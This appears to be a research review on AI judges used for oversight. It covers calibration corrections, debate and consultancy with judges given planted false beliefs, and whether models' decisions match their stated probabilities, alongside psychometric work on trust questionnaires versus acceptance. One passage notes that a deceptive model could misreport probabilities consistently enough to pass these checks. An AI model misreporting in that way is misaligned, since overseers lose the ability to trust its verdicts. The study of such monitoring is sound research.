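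*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested whether such a correction still works on a different kind of task. The judges stated the probability that an answer was correct, in eight areas including mathematics, summarisation and programming. The main test took eight small judges, fitted a correction in one area and applied it in another, which gave 448 combinations of judge and area pair.

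| Correction | Average change in Brier score (negative is better) | Share of combinations made worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platt scaling from another area | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling from another area | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling from all other areas | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling from 16 answers in the new area | −0.171 | 9% |

The judges began with an average Brier score of 0.414, far worse than the 0.25 for always stating 50%, so there was a lot of room for improvement. Each combination was tested on only 24 questions, and some of those that got worse probably did so by chance. But corrections from another area worked less well for better judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232, and Platt scaling from another area worsened its score by 0.052 on average. Fitting the same formula to 16 answers from the new area improved it by 0.052.

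Afrin and Shihab show that a judge's calibration can differ between the old and new areas even when the share of correct answers is the same, so developers who compare only those shares can miss the problem. For example, a judge might give half the answers a 25% chance of being correct and the other half a 75% chance. In the old area, those probabilities are exactly right. In the new area, the answers it gives 25% are correct 75% of the time, and those it gives 75% are correct 25% of the time. Half of all answers are correct in both areas, but the judge's calibration error is zero in the old area and 50 percentage points in the new one.

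Better probabilities also did not guarantee better acceptance decisions. Afrin and Shihab applied a rule that accepted any answer rated at least 50% and otherwise abstained, for a fixed penalty. Platt scaling fitted to the other areas cut the share accepted from 74% to 37% and raised the expected penalty from 0.507 to 0.728. This correction normally keeps the ratings in the same order, so the judge was no worse at telling good answers from bad, but many ratings now fell below the fixed 50% threshold. The judges gave no separate verdict, so the experiment can't show whether they would have accepted those answers themselves.

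### How AI judges respond to debate

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate improved human judges' verdicts. The researchers also gave the debates to AI judges, which usually already had knowledge of the subject. To create judges that started out wrong, they wrote a false general claim into the model's instructions, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Each row below covers just under 200 verdicts.

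| Judge | Planted belief | Accuracy before → after debate | Mean confidence before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | none | 85% → 79% | 86 → 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | true | 91% → 93% | 87 → 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | false | 13% → 8% | 83 → 80 |
| GPT-5.2 | none | 85% → 90% | 87 → 87 |
| GPT-5.2 | false | 17% → 6% | 77 → 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 92% → 91% | 95 → 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | false | 4% → 20% | 94 → 88 |

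When given a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 abandoned some of their few correct answers after hearing both sides of the debate. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected more errors than the other two, but it was still 88% confident on average while answering only one question in five correctly. Whenever the researchers had planted a belief, confidence fell after debate whether accuracy rose or fell, so a change in confidence was a poor guide to whether the debate had helped.

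Consultancy also affected Claude Sonnet 4 differently from human judges, who had become more confident but no more accurate. When Claude had no planted belief, its accuracy fell from 84% to 77% and its confidence fell slightly, from 85 to 81. When it had a planted belief, it seems to have deferred to the consultant, since its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% if the belief was true and rose from 11% to 21% if it was false.

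Carro and colleagues measured the effects of the planted belief and of correctness on confidence separately. In panels of AI judges, confidence was 10 points higher when an answer matched the planted belief, but only 3.5 points higher when it was correct. Among judges with a false belief, a randomly chosen correct answer had only a 10% to 37% chance of being given with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A developer who kept only the confident verdicts of such a judge would discard a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones.

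These numbers may reflect how confident the assigned character would be rather than how confident the model is. The instructions told each judge to answer authentically from its assigned perspective, but also to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The result still matters for oversight because developers routinely tell judges what to assume, and a false assumption could produce the same misplaced confidence.

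The order of the arguments affected smaller models' accuracy. With no planted belief, Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the argument for the correct answer came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma-3-4B the figures were 68% and 27%, and its average confidence was at least 93 in every condition. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no order effect when the researchers tested it with a planted belief.

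### Verdicts as training rewards

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied debate as a source of training rewards. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged the solution correct or incorrect. The researchers evaluated this verdict as the reward signal, rather than a probability, so a verdict the judge barely favoured would count as much as one it was certain of. They measured only the accuracy of the verdicts and did not train a model on them.

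Debate improved the verdicts for three of the five pairs of models tested, compared with hearing the proposer alone. For those three, the false acceptance rate, which matters most in training, fell by 7 to 10 points.

Elasky and colleagues also looked at whether the judges checked the solutions themselves. In a sample of its correct verdicts, the judge gpt-oss-20B did so 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one, when it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. Its overall performance did not detectably change, so a developer who looked only at the verdicts would have missed the difference.

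A verdict also depends on instructions about when to give it. The original prompt for the programming task told the judge to lean towards "correct" when in doubt and to name a specific failing input before calling a solution wrong. Both instructions lower the threshold for acceptance, so a verdict of "correct" needn't mean that the judge thought the solution was probably right. Other instructions pushed the opposite way, telling the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example. When the researchers removed all of these instructions together, one judge scored much higher without a critic and about the same with one. The measured benefit of debate for that pair fell from 14 points to 7.3, on a score that gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions.

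### Whether models act on their stated probabilities

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' decisions fit their stated probabilities. They used four medical tasks and four models, counting GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning as two. Each model stated the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, it saw the same evidence and chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

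The researchers tested whether a model's decision contained information about the patient that its stated probability left out, without assuming how heavily the model weighed each mistake. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease and diagnoses 40 of them with it. If the probability contains everything the model used, those 40 should be no more likely to have the disease than the other 60. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained extra information. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting the true condition by about 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

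This could mean that the models had information they didn't report. It could also happen because a model may reason differently each time it sees a case. Two answers from separate conversations would then contain more information than one, even if each accurately reflected the reasoning behind it. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) reduces the effect of this variation by asking for the probability five times and averaging the answers.

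In a second test, Yamin and colleagues checked whether decisions moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. In six others, the evidence was compatible with no movement at some points, and in one (Llama on childhood fever), the decisions sometimes moved the wrong way.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, could test the thresholds themselves, because they told the models what was at stake. Nine models considered 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the hidden werewolf in a party game and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, a model gave three judgments of probability and made 13 decisions. Twelve of the decisions described the same four thresholds in three ways. For a threshold of 20%, for instance, the prompt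 could

- tell the model to act if the probability was above 20%,
- say that missing a real case was four times as bad as a false alarm, or
- offer a bet that won four points if the event happened and lost one otherwise.

The acceptance threshold, L/(L + M), gives the same answer for the second version, with L = 1 and M = 4.

For the strongest models, a single number inferred from some of a model's answers predicted the rest well, ranking cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. One plainly stated probability provided more than 90% of that predictive power. This is good evidence that these models' stated probabilities are related to what they do.

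A model can be predictable without being coherent, for example if it always acts at 10% when told to wait for 20%. Smolin and Wilder therefore estimated the probability at which each model started to act. Of the three models they plotted, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds, while Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B were further off. Weaker models' thresholds also changed with how the decision was described. These models often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was a bet, although a person who disliked risk might do the same.

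Smolin and Wilder also measured how much a model's probability depends on the reasoning it writes beforehand. They had two models reason about each case five times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. This supports the explanation that some of the mismatch Yamin and colleagues found comes from using separate conversations.

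It also suggests a better test than any available with people, because asking a person for a probability may change their decision. Researchers can save a model's reasoning, then ask for a probability in one copy of the conversation and a decision in another. They can then compare two answers that rest on the same reasoning and did not influence each other. Smolin and Wilder generally predicted decisions better when they used answers from the same reasoning. But their tasks did not include approving another AI's work, and an AI judge may behave less consistently when it faces a persuasive argument.

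### Which human explanations carry over

People may approve an output they doubt because checking it is tiring. A model has no obvious equivalent of fatigue, though its developer may limit how much it can write before answering. When gpt-oss-20B checked less, it may simply have learned to treat a critic's message as information to summarise, although the drop looks like saved effort.

Politeness and self-image are also doubtful explanations. An employee may approve work to avoid an awkward conversation, or report caution to seem careful. These experiments don't show that models have such motives, although training on human approval could make models agreeable, with similar results. When Carro and colleagues required panels of three AI judges to reach a consensus, judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, compared with 25% when no consensus was required. The instruction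 to agree is enough to explain the increase, without assuming that the judges wanted to be liked.

Yamin and colleagues point out that researchers can't credibly pay a model for an honest probability. When they told the models they tested that squared error would determine their score, the probabilities from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed no more than they did between ordinary repeat runs. Llama's changed more, but possibly in reaction to the wording.

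AI judges, like people, can be poorly calibrated and sensitive to wording. Tian and colleagues found poor calibration in nearly every judge they tested. Sensitivity to wording appears in the effects of argument order, different descriptions of the same threshold, and the judge's instructions in the programming task. Developers can check for both problems by repeating a question with different wording and swapping the order of the answers, which is much easier with a model than with a person who remembers the first attempt.

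Deliberate misreporting is harder to rule out. A deceptive model could state a high probability that a bad output is good and then accept it, making its probability and decision consistent. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would not detect a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver, because the tests check only whether a model's probabilities and decisions could come from the same rational agent.

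## Why questionnaires and behaviour correlate weakly

Spillner and colleagues found a correlation of .25 between trust ratings and agreement with an AI, which is ordinary for psychology. Questionnaires and tasks meant to measure the same trait usually correlate weakly, partly because the scores are noisy and partly because the two instruments measure different things. A developer who hopes to use a trust survey in place of a test of acceptance can reduce the noise by collecting more data, but the survey will still measure something different from the test.

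### How noise weakens a correlation

A measure has high *reliability* if it ranks people in much the same order each time, and *validity* if it measures what the researchers say it measures. Reliability is a share of variance:

reliability = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + error variance)

A questionnaire can be reliable without measuring what it is meant to measure. In *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, people answered eight questions about how well they monitor their own thinking. Their answers were consistent with one another (a reliability of .86), but people who rated themselves higher were on average worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones in a reasoning test.

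Charles Spearman worked out how much unreliability weakens, or attenuates, a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose trust and acceptance truly correlate at 0.6, and the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and the acceptance measure 0.4. The expected observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of 0.8 × 0.4, which is 0.57, so researchers would observe about 0.34. Even if the true correlation were perfect, they would observe only 0.57. Dividing an observed correlation by the same square root estimates the true one.

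In oversight experiments, the acceptance measure is likely to be noisier than the questionnaire because each person makes so few decisions. Suppose overseers accept 73% of outputs on average, and their underlying acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If each overseer accepts each output independently with a probability equal to their underlying rate, the reliability of the measured rate depends on the number of decisions as follows.

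| Decisions per overseer | Reliability of her acceptance rate | Highest correlation possible with a questionnaire of reliability 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 15 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 75 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Participants in the experiment by Spillner and colleagues made 15 decisions and agreed with the AI 73% of the time. On the assumptions above, the correlation of .25 between trust and agreement would correspond to a true correlation of about .40. If people's underlying agreement rates varied by only 5 points, the reliability of the measured rate would be 0.16 and the corrected correlation about .66. The result is therefore compatible with either a modest or a fairly strong relationship, depending on how much the underlying rates differ between people.

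### Strong effects that rank people poorly

A task can produce a dependable effect across a group and still measure individuals unreliably. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, examined seven well-known psychological tasks. Three groups of students (50, 62 and 42 people) did some of the tasks twice, about three weeks apart. One was the Stroop task, in which people are slower to name the colour of the ink when the word spells a different colour. Nearly everyone shows this effect, and every attempt to reproduce it succeeded in one large multi-laboratory replication project. But the size of a student's slowdown in one session only moderately predicted its size in the next, with reliabilities of .60 and .66 after 720 trials per session. Across all seven tasks, the main effects had reliabilities between 0 and .82, mostly below .70. An impulsiveness questionnaire given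 to the same students had reliabilities between .70 and .91.

Hedge and colleagues call this a paradox because small differences between people make a task good for experiments but bad for ranking people. They make the average effect easier to detect, but leave little variation to correlate with another measure. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, about 90% of students adopted the AI adviser's answer in the final conversation. This is strong evidence of how readily people follow such advice, but it leaves few differences between students for a questionnaire to predict.

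The difference between two scores tends to be less reliable than either score. In a task where students had to ignore distracting arrows, their reaction times had reliabilities of .74 without conflicting arrows and .66 with them, but the difference had a reliability of only .40. Subtraction removes much of the variation between people, such as differences in general speed, but keeps the measurement error in both scores.

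One of the most useful measures of an overseer is the share of correct outputs she accepts minus the share of wrong ones, but this difference can be much less reliable than either share. If each share has a reliability of 0.7, both vary equally across overseers, and they correlate at 0.5 because some people accept more of everything, the difference has a reliability of (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. An experiment could easily find that trust doesn't predict who can tell good outputs from bad ones just because the experiment measured that ability poorly.

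Correcting a correlation for measurement noise can change the conclusion. Hedge and colleagues found a correlation of .52 between two tasks that required students to hold back a response, and correction raised it to .90. Most of the other correlations between their tasks stayed low. They warn that a corrected correlation is an estimate and shouldn't be used for statistical tests, because it combines the uncertainty in the original correlation and in both reliabilities.

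Experimenters can also design tasks that measure individual differences reliably. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes versions of the Stroop and similar tasks that did so in under 100 trials, partly by making people process the conflicting information. An oversight experiment could include more outputs on which careful and careless reviewers are likely to decide differently, and fewer that nearly everyone accepts.

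### When correction doesn't close the gap

*Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?* (Dang, King and Inzlicht, 2020) reviews large studies and meta-analyses of self-control, emotional intelligence, empathy, risk preference and creativity. The average correlations between questionnaires and behavioural tasks ranged from 0 to .20. Dang and colleagues attribute the weak correlations to the poor reliability of many tasks, but note that some reliable tasks also correlate weakly with questionnaires, and that correcting for unreliability doesn't always strengthen the correlation.

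Dang and colleagues' other explanation is that people do different things when they answer a questionnaire and when they perform a task. A task usually records how well someone performs when trying hard in one unusual, tightly structured situation, whereas a questionnaire records their impression of how they usually behave in many situations. Dang and colleagues cite research in which people who were more narcissistic, psychopathic or manipulative reported much less empathy but did no worse on reliable tests of it. They apparently could empathise but were not inclined to. An overseer might likewise check outputs well for 20 minutes in a paid experiment but rarely check them at work.

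Research on appetite for risk provides the largest body of data. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017), 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin spent a day completing 39 measures. They reported how willing they were to take risks, did behavioural tasks, mostly for money, such as choosing between lotteries, and reported how often they smoked, gambled or did other risky things.

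| Pair of measures | Average correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Two measures of stated willingness | .20 |
| Two behavioural tasks | .08 |
| Stated willingness and a behavioural task | .06 |
| Stated willingness and reported risky activities | .13 |
| A behavioural task and reported risky activities | .03 |

People's stated willingness to take risks predicted their reported activities better than their choices in laboratory tasks did. This may be partly because stated willingness and reported activities are both self-reports, and a person who likes to appear daring may exaggerate in both. But the laboratory tasks also correlated weakly with one another, which is a reason not to treat any single task as the true measure of someone's appetite for risk.

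Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data from 579,114 people on 358 measures, enough to test whether noise explains the weak correlations. Average reliability was .61 for stated willingness and .25 for behavioural tasks, and correlations between different kinds of measure were around .1 or lower. Correcting these averages for unreliability with Spearman's formula gives .1/√(.61 × .25), or about .26. That is well above .1, but still far below what would be expected from two measures of the same trait.

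Bagaïni and colleagues also found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how strongly pairs of measures correlated. Whether the two measures were of the same kind explained 7.5%, and whether they concerned the same area of life, such as health or investment, explained 11.2%. This is consistent with the attenuation formula, because if the true correlation between two measures is near zero, making them more reliable will barely raise the observed correlation.

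The case of risk preference suggests caution in assuming that behaviour is the better measure when it differs from questionnaire answers. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* reports that questionnaires predicted French pupils' school outcomes better than a behavioural task did, and that teachers' ratings predicted them best. In oversight, however, the acceptance itself usually matters, rather than a trait behind it. An overseer's decisions may be noisy, and so a poor guide to what she would approve next time, but a record of them still shows accurately what she approved.

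### Asking about the same act

In 1977, Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein proposed that an attitude predicts an act well only if researchers measure both at the same level of specificity, matching them in action, target, context and time. Psychologists now call this the principle of compatibility (Granados Samayoa and Albarracín, *Beliefs and Belief-to-Behavior Inferences*, 2025).

Trust ratings and acceptance often differ in all four respects:

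| | A typical trust item, "The AI tool was reliable" | One acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action | none mentioned | approving an answer |
| Target | the system | this answer |
| Context | unspecified | three minutes, no access to an expert |
| Time | the whole session | now |

To match the question more closely to the behaviour, researchers can ask the overseer how likely she is to approve a particular kind of answer under particular conditions, or they can average her acceptances over many answers and compare the average with her opinion of the system. Averaging also makes the behavioural measure more reliable, so a higher correlation could come from the closer match, the greater reliability, or both. A question specific enough to predict acceptance almost perfectly may do little more than ask the overseer to state her decision in advance.

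Even a specific belief may have little effect on behaviour. Granados Samayoa and Albarracín cite a review of meta-analyses in which beliefs correlated with behaviour at .17 on average, compared with .45 for habits. They use this comparison to answer critics who blame the low figure for beliefs on the unreliability of measuring an act only once. If unreliable measurement were the whole problem, habits would also correlate weakly with behaviour.

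This is a good argument against noise as a complete explanation, but the comparison favours habits. In one of their examples, past flu vaccination predicted vaccination in the current year (r = .55) better than the belief that the vaccine causes flu did (r = −.30). Past vaccination is the same act that the researchers want to predict, while the belief is about one of its supposed consequences. Some of the difference may therefore come from compatibility rather than from a stronger effect of habit.

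Granados Samayoa and Albarracín propose that a belief affects behaviour when a person reasons from it to an action, a step they call a belief-to-behaviour inference. Someone can believe that an AI often makes mistakes without ever concluding that she should check its next answer. One critic objected that this is close to saying that beliefs lead to actions when people are thinking about how to act. Granados Samayoa and Albarracín reply that the theory is testable because it predicts that a person's goals, motivation and mental capacity affect whether she makes the inference. To test this with overseers, researchers could remind all of them of the AI's error rate but ask only half what that rate implies for the answer on the screen. If the question reduced acceptance of the AI's answers without changing estimates of its error rate, the missing inference would be the likely cause of the gap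 between stated confidence and behaviour.

### What trust scales measure and predict

The influential review *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) described trust as an attitude that guides reliance, so people tend to use automation they trust and reject automation they don't. Many researchers have since measured trust with questionnaires and treated the scores as a guide to whether people will use the automation.

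The questionnaires cover several different things. The short scale in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) has three statements: that the person could trust the AI tool, was confident in it and found it reliable. A longer scale, reproduced in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), also covers whether the system is fast, has predictable outputs and outperforms a novice, and whether the person likes using it. A slow system that is always right would lose points for speed, although slowness is no reason to reject its answers.

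Researchers also disagree about how many things a scale measures. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2025) found that two related measures, trust and distrust, fitted people's answers to a standard questionnaire better than the single score it was designed to produce. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), by contrast, participants rated each of 15 AI predictions on how much they trusted it, how trustworthy it seemed and how accurate they thought it was, and the three ratings correlated at .87 to .93. People may treat these as the same question, at least when they answer all three about one prediction in quick succession.

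*The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually direct test of how well such scales predict reliance. In the study, 385 people in Britain each read a description of a patient's symptoms and said whether they would seek emergency care, see a doctor within days or wait. They then read advice from an AI, chose again and filled in several questionnaires. The analysis covers the 146 people whose first choice differed from the advice and records whether each switched to it.

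| Questionnaire | What it concerns | Correlation with switching (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Propensity to Trust | technology in general | .07 (−.10 to .23) |
| Trust in Automated Systems | the system | .24 (.09 to .39) |
| TAIGHA, trust items | this piece of advice | .35 (.20 to .49) |

The correlation rises as the questions come closer to the decision, as the principle of compatibility predicts. The new scale includes statements about feeling comfortable following the advice and positive about relying on it, which come close to describing the decision to follow it. Kopka and colleagues conclude that a scale for a specific use predicts behaviour better than a general one. That is plausible, but with 146 people, the difference between .24 and .35 could be due to chance.

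Even .35 is fairly low, and noise in the new questionnaire can't explain this, because its trust items had a reliability of .94. But the behavioural measure was a single yes or no, which limits how high the correlation can be. Suppose trust scores follow a bell curve, and everyone above a certain score switches and no one below it does. Trust then determines the choice completely, yet the correlation is only .80 if half the people switch and .58 if 90% do. Kopka and colleagues' result could therefore reflect a somewhat stronger relationship than .35 suggests. But participants filled in the questionnaire after deciding, and those who had just taken the advice had a reason to say they felt comfortable with it, which could have raised the correlation.

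Correlations tend to be higher when the behaviour is also self-reported. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) reports that trust correlated at .44 with how often people said they used generative AI and at .59 with how important they said it was to them. Frequent users may well trust AI more, but people who tend to pick high numbers on rating scales will also raise these correlations, whatever they actually do. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reports that the three-item scale predicts what people *intend* to do, which is not the same as predicting what they accept.

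Questionnaire answers and behaviour seem only weakly related across studies. Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed automation research in *The relationship of trust and dependence* and found that, on average, the correlation across people between trust and dependence (the field's term for relying on a system) was quite low. They also found that when experiments made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. Jones and colleagues' students likewise sometimes recognised a bad adviser in their ratings but followed it no less.

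*Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, found a stronger correlation of .43 between trust and following the AI's recommendation across all participants. But the correlation was negative within each of three groups that saw different explanations (−.35, −.17 and −.35, although the middle figure could be chance). This can happen if an interface that raises trust also raises agreement with the AI, while the more trusting people in each group agree slightly less. The overall correlation then reflects differences between interfaces, so a developer who used it to pick out the overly trusting users of one interface would pick the wrong people.

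In that experiment, people with lower trust did use the underlying evidence more often (r = −.29), and one explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A trust survey may therefore predict checking better than acceptance, since a distrustful person who checks a correct answer will usually accept it.

Even a scale that predicted reliance perfectly wouldn't show whether people rely on the AI at the right times. Two overseers could each accept 80% of outputs and report the same trust, while one rejects only wrong outputs and the other rejects only correct ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed studies that try to measure appropriate reliance directly. They conclude that trust ratings are a poor guide to it and that researchers haven't agreed on how to define it.

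### How averaging produces a high correlation

Some studies report very high correlations between trust and behaviour because the researchers averaged over many decisions before calculating the correlation. In a hypothetical experiment, overseers rate their trust from 0 to 10 before each decision, with equal numbers of decisions at every level. They accept 30% of outputs at level 0, and the rate rises by 4 percentage points per level to 70% at level 10.

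Across single decisions, trust correlates with acceptance at only .25, because many people accept and many reject at every trust level. If the researchers instead correlate the 11 trust levels with the acceptance rate at each level, the result depends on how many decisions they averaged.

| Decisions at each trust level | Approximate correlation between trust level and acceptance rate |
| --- | --- |
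| 1 | .25 |
| 20 | .76 |
| 100 | .93 |
| 500 | .99 |

The relationship between trust and acceptance is identical in every row. For a single-decision correlation of r and n decisions per level, the correlation after averaging is roughly

r ÷ √(r² + (1 − r²)/n)

which approaches 1 as n grows, however small r is. If acceptance rose by only 1 point per level, from 45% to 55%, the correlation across single decisions would be .06. With 1,000 decisions per level, the averaged correlation would still be about .89.

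Srinivasan and Thomason found correlations of .80 to .95 between trust levels and switch rates, but they calculated these from averaged data. To compare them with the correlation of .25 from Spillner and colleagues, readers need either the slope (how many percentage points acceptance rises with each point of trust) or the correlation before averaging.

Averaging 100 decisions by one overseer gives researchers a better estimate of her tendency to accept, so if the correlation with trust ratings rises as a result, the rise reflects better measurement. Averaging decisions by different overseers who gave the same trust rating is misleading when the aim is to learn how well a person's rating predicts what she will do, because it removes the differences between those overseers.

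### Which gaps noise can explain

Noise could largely explain the weak correlations between trust and reliance across people in some experiments, especially those with few decisions per person. Spillner and colleagues found a correlation of .25, and researchers commonly want .70 from two measures of one thing. Correcting for unreliability would close that gap if the agreement rate had a reliability of about .14, assuming .90 for the questionnaire. That is low for 15 decisions but possible if people differed little in their underlying tendency to agree. For risk preference, researchers have estimated the reliabilities from very large samples, and most of the gap between statements and behaviour remains after correcting for unreliability. *Do Rating and Task Measures of Control Abilities Assess the Same Thing?* reaches a similar conclusion about self-control, where ratings and tasks seem to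 capture different aspects of the ability.

Random error can weaken a correlation but can't systematically reverse it. If the negative correlations within the fact-checking groups are real, more reliable measures would make them more strongly negative.

Unreliable scores also can't easily explain differences between group averages, because random errors in individual scores mostly cancel out in a large group. When Spillner and colleagues made people answer before seeing the AI's advice, acceptance of wrong advice rose but average trust didn't. A noisy questionnaire could have made a small change in trust harder to detect, but wouldn't have hidden a large one. Noise is also a poor explanation for Patton and Wickens's finding that the automation's accuracy affects ratings more strongly than dependence, although the "twice as fast" estimate depends on how researchers put ratings and behaviour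 on a common scale.

Researchers could use existing data to settle much of the uncertainty about why trust and acceptance correlate weakly across people. They could split each person's decisions into two halves of similar difficulty, calculate the acceptance rate in each, and correlate the two rates across people. A low correlation would mean that the experiment can't rank people by how readily they accept, so no questionnaire could predict the ranking well. If the two rates were strongly correlated but trust still correlated with acceptance at only .25, the questionnaire would be measuring something other than the tendency to accept.

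## Stated beliefs and choices in economic experiments

The questions in a trust survey may not be about the decision they are meant to predict. Experimental economists reduce this problem by asking people what they believe about the same event their choice depends on. In the standard test, two people play a game for money. Each player states the probability that her opponent will make each possible move, and chooses her own move. The experimenter then counts how often the player's move was the *best response* to her stated belief, meaning the move with the highest expected payoff if the belief is right. If players care only about their own winnings, the experimenter knows the stakes, because the rules set the payoffs.

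### One game, worked through

In *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs* (Nyarko and Schotter, 2002), pairs of New York University students played the following game 60 times. Each cell gives Player 1's points and then Player 2's. Each point was worth 5 cents.

| | Player 2 plays Green | Player 2 plays Red |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 plays Green | 6, 2 | 3, 5 |
| Player 1 plays Red | 3, 5 | 5, 3 |

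Suppose Player 1 believes her opponent will play Green with probability g. She expects 6g + 3(1 − g) = 3 + 3g points from playing Green and 3g + 5(1 − g) = 5 − 2g from playing Red. Green is therefore her best response whenever g is above 0.4. If g is 0.7, for example, she expects 5.1 points from Green and 3.6 from Red.

The formula for the acceptance threshold gives the same answer. If she wrongly plays Green, she gets 3 points when she could have had 5, so L = 2. If she wrongly plays Red, she gets 3 when she could have had 6, so M = 3. The threshold is 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4.

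Players wrote down their probabilities before each move and earned up to 10 cents a round for accuracy, under a rule equivalent to the Brier score. They had very little incentive to be precise, since a player who believed a probability was 70% but reported 60% lost an expected tenth of a cent.

The 28 players made 1,680 choices, and 1,272 of them (76%) were best responses to the player's stated belief. Random choices would have matched half the time. Nyarko and Schotter also predicted the choices from beliefs they calculated from either the opponent's last move or the average of all the opponent's past moves. Only about 55% of choices were best responses to those calculated beliefs, so the stated beliefs evidently contained information about what players were going to do.

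In Nyarko and Schotter's experiment, players' stated beliefs predicted the opponent's moves no better than the opponent's average past play did. Players earned $4.26 on average for accuracy and would have earned $4.43 by reporting that average. Nyarko and Schotter consider whether players chose a move first and then wrote down a belief to justify it. Their data count against one version of this idea, in which players based their moves on the opponent's average past play, but not against the idea in general. Similarly, an overseer might decide to approve an output and then state 80% because that seems a suitable number for an approved output. Her probability would agree with her decision without having guided it.

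### How often choices fit beliefs

Other researchers have found both higher and lower rates. *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* (Wolff and Folli, 2024) lists seven earlier studies with rates from 52% to 89%. The lowest rate comes from *Stated beliefs and play in normal-form games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2008), which used 14 games with three possible moves for each player. *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games* (Rey-Biel, 2009) reports a rate of 67% in ten games of the same size. In both experiments, people played each game only once. *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games* (Alempaki, Colman and colleagues, 2019) reports 54% in eight more such games.

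A rate of 67% is more impressive with three options than with two, because random choices match the stated belief less often. The last column of the table corrects for this, as kappa does for agreement between graders. It gives the share of choices that must have followed the stated belief if the rest were random.

| Experiment | Options | Best responses by chance | Best responses observed | Corrected for chance |
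| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | 50% | 76% | 51% |
| Rey-Biel | 3 | 33% | 67% | 51% |
| Alempaki and colleagues | 3 | 33% | 54% | 31% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | 33% | 52% | 28% |
| Wolff and Folli | 4 | 25% | 68% | 58% |

The number of options doesn't explain the differences once we correct for chance. But the corrected figures are probably too high, because people who ignore their beliefs don't necessarily choose at random. For example, a player who always picks the move with the best average payoff will often choose the best response without thinking about her opponent.

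Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker argue that people think about a game differently when choosing a move than when stating a belief. In a working-paper version of their study, they report that players seemed to consider the opponent's incentives more when stating beliefs. A player might work out that her opponent will probably pick a certain column because it pays him well, yet choose her own row as if he were picking at random.

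The experiment by Alempaki and colleagues fits this account. On average, players gave a probability of 52% to the move an opponent would make if he assumed that they were choosing at random. But they chose the best reply to that move only 41% of the time. Half of their own choices were the ones they would have made if they had assumed that the *opponent* was choosing at random. (These percentages overlap, because the same move was sometimes right on both assumptions.)

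### Random choices and other motives

A simpler explanation is that people make random mistakes, and make more of them when mistakes are cheap. Economists often model this with a logistic curve, on which the probability of choosing the better of two options is

1/(1 + e^(−λd))

where d is its advantage in expected payoff and λ is how strongly choices respond to that advantage. If λ is zero, people choose at random. Nyarko and Schotter's estimate of λ is about 0.57 per point, which implies roughly the following for Player 1.

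| Probability she gives to Green | Best response | Its advantage | Predicted chance that she chooses it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | Red | 0.5 points (2.5 cents) | 57% |
| 45% | Green | 0.25 points (1.25 cents) | 54% |
| 70% | Green | 1.5 points (7.5 cents) | 70% |
| 100% | Green | 3 points (15 cents) | 85% |

On these estimates, beliefs influence choices, but less than they should. Even a player who is certain of her opponent's move makes the wrong choice 15% of the time. The sums at stake were small, so players may not have cared much about choosing correctly.

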